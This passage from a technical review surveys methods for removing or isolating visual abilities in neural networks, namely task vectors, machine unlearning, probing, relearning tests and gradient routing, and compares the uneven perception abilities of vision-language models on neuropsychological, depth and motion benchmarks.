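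Later work has made the subtraction more selective. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the vectors for different tasks closer to perpendicular. Adding this penalty to one existing method lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks by a further 10.18 points in a large CLIP model, without harming ImageNet accuracy. Because some of this separation comes from the penalty, the result is weaker evidence of how the original model was organised.

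Weak edits in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) were quite selective, but stronger ones also did serious damage to other tasks. The paper subtracted task vectors from other models and averaged the results over six edited models. At a strength of 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories) and 1.7 on ImageNet. Doubling the strength raised these losses to 35.2, 4.6 and 6.7 points. In a test of much stronger edits, going from a strength of 2 to 4 lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by only another 8 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 47.0% to 21.6%.

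The trade-off also varied between models. OpenCLIP-L lost 27.6 points on the unwanted task and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, while EVA-CLIP-L lost 38.2 and 8.1. OpenCLIP-L kept the most CIFAR-100 accuracy at every edit strength, whichever family of models supplied the vector, so how selectively a task can be removed seems to depend on the model being edited.

### Making a model forget a category

Machine unlearning methods are designed to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without fully retraining it. For an image classifier, these data are often all the pictures of one category. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had been trained from scratch without them.

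Most methods continue training the model with a different objective. Random Label gives the unwanted pictures random labels. NegGrad+ increases the model's error on these pictures while keeping it low on the others. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the unwanted pictures and match them on the rest. SalUn resembles Random Label but changes only the weights that matter most for the unwanted pictures.

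These methods work very well when judged by the model's answers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied all four to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the forgotten category fell from 94.0% to zero every time, and average accuracy on the other nine categories stayed between 91.4% and 93.2%.

However, an edit that severely damages a model can look selective, and even beneficial, if the model is tested only on the collection that contains the target pictures. In one experiment from *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025), simple fine-tuning cut CLIP's accuracy on the target pictures from 81.3% to zero and raised its accuracy on the rest of the collection from 70.4% to 92.6%. But its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 0.3% on ImageNet and from 60.9% to 1.1% on pictures of food.

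### Making a video generator forget a movement

Unlearning a movement is closer to removing an ability, though still much narrower than losing motion perception. In *FOMO*, Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026) edited HunyuanVideo, a model that generates video from a written prompt. They wanted it to stop showing a movement such as running while keeping the person and the scene.

For each movement, they wrote a pair of prompts, one with the unwanted movement and one with a substitute, such as dancing and standing. They then looked for attention heads whose outputs differed most between frames compared with how much they varied within a frame. In each frame, they found the patch that best matched the word for the movement, then included other patches in proportion to how similar these heads' outputs were there. This gave a mask, *M*, with values from 0 to 1. The training target for the heads'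 output was:

*H\* = H + αM(H′ − H)*

*H* is the original model's output for the unwanted prompt, *H′* is its output for the substitute and *α* sets the strength. Suppose one number in the output is 2 for running and 5 for standing. If *α* is 1 and the mask is 0.8, the target is 4.4. Where the mask is zero, the target stays at 2. Training also penalised changes outside the mask.

Across six movements, the share of videos showing the unwanted movement fell from 96.7% to 12.5%, as judged by a vision-language model. Fighting and sticking out the tongue disappeared, while running remained in 20% of clips. Similarity to the original videos averaged 0.70 on a measure based on DINO features, where 1 means no difference. This shows that much of the scene survived, but the score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two ordinary videos from the same prompt would be. The score also doesn't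 show whether a model that had unlearned running could still generate walking.

The object tests compare the unwanted object with other objects. A classifier recognised the requested object in 71.1% of the original model's videos. After unlearning, it recognised the unwanted object in only 7.6% of videos but other objects in 66.6%. SAFREE, which changes how the model processes the prompt but not its weights, lowered both figures to 36.0%, so it impaired other objects as much as the unwanted one.

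Protecting the scene made unlearning less complete. In a test on nudity, 80% of the original model's videos were unsafe. Training only to remove the concept cut this to 4%, but the figure was 26% with the penalty added outside the mask and 44% with it applied to the whole picture. The penalty did make the videos more similar to the originals, with the masked version raising the DINO score from 0.54 to 0.68.

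Rudnik and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional weights, whose effect the model adds to that of the originals. Deleting the additional weights would immediately restore running. A developer could prevent this simple reversal by merging the two sets before release, but the edit may still have changed only how the model responds to a prompt for running. Gao and colleagues report that fine-tuning an image generator on seemingly unrelated pictures can restore a supposedly unlearned concept.

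### Looking for the forgotten category inside the model

To distinguish suppression from removal, researchers examine the edited model's internal features. Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on the features just before the final classifier, using labelled pictures of all the categories. The most important comparison is with a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten categories. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten categories only. For Tiny-ImageNet, the models had to forget 20 of the 200 categories.

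| Model | CIFAR-10, one category: answers | CIFAR-10: probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 categories: answers | Tiny-ImageNet: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without them | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 30.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 0% | 54.7% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Random Label | 0% | 92.5% | 1.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 3.4% | 56.5% |

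After Random Label or SalUn, the CIFAR-10 classifier never named the forgotten category, but a probe recognised it almost as well as before. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly found that a probe could easily recognise the forgotten category after several methods had reduced a classifier's accuracy on it to zero.

A high probe score alone does not establish suppression. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model had never trained on the forgotten category, but a probe still reached 77.4%, because features that distinguish the other nine categories also help distinguish a tenth. Probe scores for NegGrad+ and SCRUB were not detectably higher than the retrained model's. When one category of CIFAR-100 was forgotten, the retrained model's probe score of 85.2% was higher than that of any unlearned model. The evidence for suppression is much clearer on Tiny-ImageNet, where all four methods left probe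 scores at least 24 points above the retrained model's.

Gao and colleagues trace the gap between the model's answers and the probe results to the final classifier. This classifier has a set of weights for each category, which normally points towards the average features of that category's pictures. After unlearning, the weights for the remaining categories still matched their features, but those for the forgotten category did not. The forgotten category's pictures could still form a compact group, and the model had lost only the link between that group and its name.

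### Relearning from a few examples

Another test measures how easily the model can regain what it lost. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) applied two versions of this test to ten unlearning methods. Both versions change only the final classifier. The version from earlier work averages the features of five real pictures of the forgotten category and uses the result to restore the category's weights.

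Their own version uses random lists of numbers instead of pictures. It makes each list the size of the feature layer and runs it through the final classifier. It labels the lists classified with the lowest confidence as the forgotten category, keeps the predicted labels for those classified with the highest confidence, and trains the classifier on both. The table gives accuracy on real pictures of the forgotten category, averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 categories.

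| Model | After unlearning | After five real pictures | After random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the category | 0% | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 1.4% | 33.2% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 1.8% | 23.1% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 44.4% | 80.9% |
| DELETE | 0% | 75.9% | 95.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 70.9% | 96.2% |

Two other unlearning methods, DELETE and Bad Teacher, had left the category almost intact. The Bad Teacher model lost about 4 points on the other categories when it relearned from random features, and almost nothing when it relearned from five pictures. In a plot of the Bad Teacher model's features for one forgotten category, the pictures still formed a tight cluster, whereas Negative Gradient+ had scattered them among other categories.

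Random numbers could teach the retrained model a category it had never seen, probably because classifiers tend to give uncertain predictions for pictures from an unfamiliar category. A model that learns to assign uncertain inputs to the missing category will therefore label some of those pictures correctly, even if it has no specific knowledge of them. Only recovery beyond the retrained model's 32.7% suggests that specific knowledge of the category survived.

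On CIFAR-10, the probes and the relearning tests give fairly similar results, with SCRUB and NegGrad+ near or below the retrained model and SalUn well above it. But SCRUB did worse on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, random features restored its accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 46.7% for the retrained model. On Tiny-ImageNet, five real pictures restored it to 59.2%, compared with 4.2% for the retrained model. A method that seems to remove a category from one classifier may only suppress it in another.

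A failed attempt to restore a category doesn't prove that the model has lost it, either. After DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 categories together, random features recovered none of the lost accuracy, but five real pictures per category raised accuracy on those categories to 39.0%. With the same pictures, the retrained model reached only 8.2%.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tried to make classifiers forget individual training pictures instead of whole categories. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%. For many unlearning methods, fine-tuning on only the remaining pictures then raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%, so general learning cannot explain the recovery. V-JEPA showed a similar partial recovery when Yang and colleagues removed heads and then retrained its MLP layers.

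These tests are harder to apply to whole abilities, because they need a model that never had the ability. A researcher could train such a model on pictures without writing to test reading, and perhaps on still frames to test motion. No such training set exists for depth, because nearly every photograph contains depth cues. The best available substitute might be an untrained network. But it would make normal relearning look slower than it should, because it would also lack the general visual features that help a model learn depth.

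### An edit that succeeds in the wrong place

Gao and colleagues also applied existing unlearning methods while changing only the final classifier. Judged by the model's answers, this worked about as well as editing the whole network. The features that distinguish the category come from all the earlier layers, which this edit leaves unchanged. A successful edit therefore identifies one place where a developer can block an ability, but the ability may depend mostly on other parts of the network.

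Ablation is more informative than unlearning about which parts of a model an ability depends on, because the researcher chooses which parts to disable, and losing the ability shows that the model was using them. In unlearning, the training procedure determines the changes, and it can make a model give wrong answers by adding something new instead of removing what produced the right ones. For example, a reading model could learn to answer "no text" whenever it detects writing. It would fail every reading test, but it would still need to detect the writing to give that answer.

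Gao and colleagues tied each category's final-layer weights to the average features of its pictures. The classifier could then no longer change independently of the features, so unlearning had to change the features themselves. This substantially lowered the accuracy of probes on the forgotten category while preserving accuracy on the others.

### Training the separation into the network

A developer who knows in advance which ability may have to go can prepare for its removal during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which weights learn from which data. Each example passes through the whole network as usual. But when the error travels back to correct the weights, a mask blocks it from some parts:

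*output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)*

Here *a* is a unit's activity, and "stop" passes it forwards but blocks corrections from passing back. The weights that produced *a* learn from this example if *m* is 1 but not if *m* is 0. The unit's output is the same in both cases.

Cloud and colleagues' image experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, to encode each handwritten digit as 32 numbers. The digits 0 to 4 could train only the top 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. The experiment also added penalties, mainly one that pushes all 32 numbers towards zero. Reconstructing a 3 doesn't train the bottom 16 numbers, so the penalty should keep them near zero for that digit.

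They trained a new decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone, to test whether that half still carried information about the digits 0 to 4. This resembles a strict probe, because the decoder is non-linear and is trained on examples of every digit. The table gives the average error per pixel, so a high error in the first column means the information is missing.

| How the network was trained | Error on 0 to 4 | Error on 5 to 9 |
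|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither, with all ten digits | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, with only 5 to 9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only 5 to 9, with a penalty towards zero | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With both routing and penalties, the new decoder produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Deleting the top half would therefore remove these digits and leave the others. Penalties alone did not split the digits between the halves.

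The fourth row shows why Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural". An autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 represented 0 to 4 just as well, because all the digits consist of similar strokes. The network had no separate store of knowledge about a 3 to delete until the training procedure created one. The same kind of sharing let probes recognise a category in models retrained without it.

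Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-layer convolutional classifier and the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, routing half of them to each side. The categories separated clearly, but the network's overall accuracy fell significantly, and brief checks suggested that the routing caused the drop, not the penalty. When two groups of categories cannot share features, the network has to learn each group's features from fewer pictures. A clean double dissociation in such a network would show that the two groups can be kept apart with some loss of accuracy, but not whether ordinary training separates them.

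Routing needs labels marking which examples involve the unwanted ability, though perhaps not every example has to be labelled. In language models, Cloud and colleagues found that routing a small set of labelled words also caused related, unlabelled words to be handled in the same part of the network. If this happened in vision too, a developer could label some of the pictures that contain writing and confine much of the network's reading ability to a removable block. The objects in those pictures would need separate treatment, or the block would learn to recognise them as well. Sorting pictures cannot isolate depth, so the developer would have to give the network a separate depth task and route only that task's corrections.

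## Uneven abilities in undamaged models

Training alone can leave a model without a particular ability. Several vision-language models, for example, name objects at least as well as people do but often fail to tell whether two lines have the same length. Researchers can study such models by sending them pictures and questions, without access to their weights.

These comparisons support a weaker conclusion than an ablation does. If a model can name objects but cannot judge depth, naming objects does not require judging depth. The two abilities might still use the same parts in a model that has both, as judging shape and position did in some of Bullinaria's networks. A network trained only on shapes would be able to judge shape but not position, but this would not show how a network trained on both divides its units.

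### Tests made for neurological patients

In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) tested the versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro available in late 2024. They used 51 tests from six collections, most of them designed to find visual problems in patients. In some tests, the models had to judge whether two lines were parallel or two circles were the same size. In others, they had to match abstract shapes, identify overlapping letters or name drawings of objects.

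Tangtartharakul and Storrs compared the models with healthy people, using published scores for 24 tests and collecting the rest online from 60 people. They used the clinical criterion for impairment, a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. GPT-4o and Claude each met this criterion on 18 of the 50 tests that had a usable standard deviation, and Gemini met it on 16. If healthy scores follow a bell curve, a typical person would meet the criterion on about one test in 50.

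The models slightly outperformed people on tests of object recognition, including naming objects from outlines or silhouettes. They did much worse on simple judgements of length, size and orientation, and on tests that required grouping parts of a figure. The models had similar patterns of scores, with correlations above 0.79 between every pair. Since three companies built them separately, the cause is probably something the models share, such as training on pictures and captions from the web.

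The format of the tests could explain part of the pattern. Most recognition tests asked for a name, whereas most of the simpler tests asked the model to compare or match pictures. But Tangtartharakul and Storrs had the models name three letters or shapes in a picture, first side by side and then overlapping. The models did as well as people on the first version and considerably worse on the second. Both versions required naming, so overlap causes a difficulty separate from naming.

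Some of the other failures are harder to interpret. Eleven tests had only five questions each, so one mistake lowered the score by 20 points. Several others gave full marks for sharing a human preference, such as which of two altered shapes looks more like the original, and a model that disagreed with people may still have seen the shapes.

The results also provide little evidence about motion or depth. Tangtartharakul and Storrs left out four motion tests because the models couldn't process the animations, and they left out a test with drawings of depth because it had only two examples.

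### GPT-4o and o4-mini on standard vision tasks

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested depth perception in seven models that newer ones have since replaced. The models answered in text and could not give a distance for every pixel, so Ramachandran and colleagues divided each picture into small regions of similar colour and texture, chose pairs of regions at random and asked which was farther away. They then used the answers to rank all the regions in the picture by distance.

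The table compares four of the models with networks built for each task. Grouping means finding all the pixels in the same object as a marked point, and its score measures how much the selected pixels overlap with the correct area.

| Model | Naming ImageNet pictures | Grouping | Choosing the farther region |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 46.0% | 74.1% |
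| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 55.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 41.7% | 68.1% |
| Specialised networks | 90.9% | 72.4% | 93.7% |

o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was the best of the seven at comparing distances but trailed GPT-4o by 21 points at naming. No single scale of overall visual quality can produce this crossed pattern. But the two models differ in their weights and training, so the pattern does not show that damage to either one could separate the abilities. The usual assumption about patients, that their brains were organised alike before the injury, is much less plausible for these two models.

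The lead on depth was also small. When the models ranked whole pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the true order slightly better than o4-mini, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.58. The naming test presented several pictures at once, and o4-mini's accuracy improved when each batch contained fewer, so part of its deficit in naming may have been a difficulty with long inputs.

None of the models was good at depth. Even with a blank picture, the model answered correctly 54.2% of the time, because it tended to assume that higher regions were farther away. o4-mini's improvement over that baseline was about half the specialised network's, and GPT-4o's was about two fifths. Two larger reasoning models, o1 and o3, also beat GPT-4o by more on depth and surface direction than on naming and similar tasks. This suggests that working through a comparison in words can partly make up for weak depth perception.

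### Motion that no single frame shows

*Video-Index* (2026) found that models kept much of their accuracy on many video benchmarks when the order of events was disrupted. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) made this impossible in *Time Blindness* by using 451 videos in which every frame looks like random noise.

For a hidden word or object, they start with two fixed patterns of random dots, *N₁* and *N₂*. The brightness of the pixel at column *x* and row *y* in frame *t* is:

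*F(x, y, t) = N₁(x, y + vt) inside the shape*
*F(x, y, t) = N₂(x, y − vt) outside it*

If *v* is 2, the dots inside the shape move two pixels per frame in one direction and those outside move two pixels the other way. The shape is visible only while the video plays. A third kind of video hides a moving scene by animating only the dots that fall on nearer surfaces.

Six people identified 98% of the words, objects and scenes, while every model scored 0%. The benchmark's project page, *Time Blindness* (2026), lists more than 25 models, and the newest include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. It has no scores for the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

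The models could recognise many of the hidden things once the motion was made visible in still frames. Upadhyay and colleagues used a conventional program to find where the direction of movement changed and drew those boundaries onto the frames. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0% to 59.1% overall, and to 83.3% on objects, but only to 3.5% on moving scenes. For objects, therefore, it mainly lacked a way to find the outline from movement.

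Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that current architectures cannot extract information carried only by motion. They report that two vision-language models still scored 0% after being trained on 400 of the videos, and that two encoders, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, did no better than chance after being trained to detect whether a clip contained a hidden shape.

The V-JEPA 2 encoder does register motion, since Joseph and colleagues recovered the direction of a moving ball from it almost perfectly. It failed at the more specific task of separating a shape from its background when only movement distinguishes them. The scoring also gives no credit for partial success, so a model that detected dots moving in opposite directions but could not name the shape would still get 0%.

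In more ordinary videos, models detect changes in a scene's contents more easily than changes in the order of events. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as reversed actions. Going from the 7-billion to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL raised the spatial score from 19.3% to 56.2%, while the temporal score stayed just under 3%. A larger model can therefore be much better at one task without being better at the other, but this doesn't show which parts of the model are used for each.

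### Current models on still pictures

The leading models of late 2026 answer most simple visual questions correctly, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

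Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. How uneven the models' abilities are depends on the share of questions that tested perception. If half did, the error rate on those questions would be 2.7 times the rate on the rest, but if 73% did, the two rates would be equal. The exam also concentrates on known weaknesses, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

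Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. o4-mini's good results on depth don't contradict this, because Ramachandran and colleagues were comparing different models. When they varied how long o4-mini itself reasoned, they found no clear trend.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for 21 visual abilities, using 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. A model gets credit for a question if any of three tries is right. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, scored 89.9% on recognising shapes, 84.0% on tracing lines and 27.5% on counting. It scored higher than Qwen-3.8-Max on recognising patterns in grids (92.6% to 63.0%) but lower on recognising written characters (53.9% to 66.9%). As with GPT-4o and o4-mini, which model scores higher depends on the ability.

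These scores underestimate how often the models succeed at ordinary tasks, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. Some of the counting questions are also demanding. In one, the correct answer is 106 rings of the same colour, and four models gave answers from 16 to 171. Counting that many rings requires a systematic procedure as well as good perception.

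Neither benchmark tests motion, since both use text and still images, and *HumanSightBench* has no category for depth. A narrower study, *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), reports that vision-language models fail to perceive a surface's slant from its texture, one cue to depth. A test that scored recognition, motion and depth separately in the same current models and on the same scenes would be more useful here than any of these studies.

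### Why an undamaged model may fail a test

A low score may reflect gaps in the training data. Captions on the web usually name the things in a picture and rarely say which of two lines is longer, so Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that models have little opportunity to learn such comparisons. Further training can fill some gaps. A model in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained to be sensitive to motion, scored 58.1% on matched videos. It scored only 13.2% with shuffled frames and 7.4% with a single frame, where guessing would give 13.3%, so it had evidently learned to use the order of the frames. Other gaps are harder to fill, since further training on the noise videos failed, at least with 400 examples.

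Image resolution can also matter, because shrinking a picture can remove details that a model needs to recognise. It is unlikely to explain the neuropsychological results, since the models received pictures of 512 by 512 pixels while the people tested online saw them at 256 by 256. It could matter more in *HumanSightBench*, where people could zoom in on the originals and Su and colleagues resized the pictures for only some models. Qwen-3.8-Max received resized pictures and GPT-6 Astra did not, so the difference between their scores may partly reflect the resizing.

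For video, the equivalent of resolution is frame rate. People identified 95% of the hidden content in the noise videos at 20 frames per second, 59% at 10 and none at 1, so a model that received only one frame per second would fail for the same reason a person would. Upadhyay and colleagues tested four models at rates up to 30 frames per second, and all still scored 0%.

In other cases, the image encoder may supply the information but the language model may fail to use it. Tangtartharakul and Storrs cite work by Huang and colleagues on open models, which found that encoders represented properties such as length well enough but that the language models needed further training to use them. One reading error in *HumanSightBench* could have a similar cause. When a speech bubble contained the invented word "cirto", four models all answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on each of three tries. They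 may have registered the letters and then replaced them with a word that suited the bubble. A benchmark that scores only answers would count this as poor reading whether or not the models had registered the letters.

The way a task is posed can change the score as much as a large ablation does. Ramachandran and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for the coordinates of objects, which gave a detection score of 17.7%. They then divided the picture into a grid, asked which cells contained the object, and repeated this on smaller and smaller areas. The score rose to 60.6% with the same weights. Someone who tried only the direct question might have concluded that the model could hardly locate objects.

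A researcher with access to a model's weights can separate some of these explanations. Suppose a model names objects well but cannot identify the nearer of two. If a probe on its image encoder recovers the objects' distances no better than a probe given only their positions in the picture, the encoder probably never learned depth in a form the probe can read. If the probe on the encoder does better, the fault lies in the later parts of the model or in the question. Further training of those later parts might then give the model both abilities, which it must have before an ablation can test whether it can lose one and keep the other.
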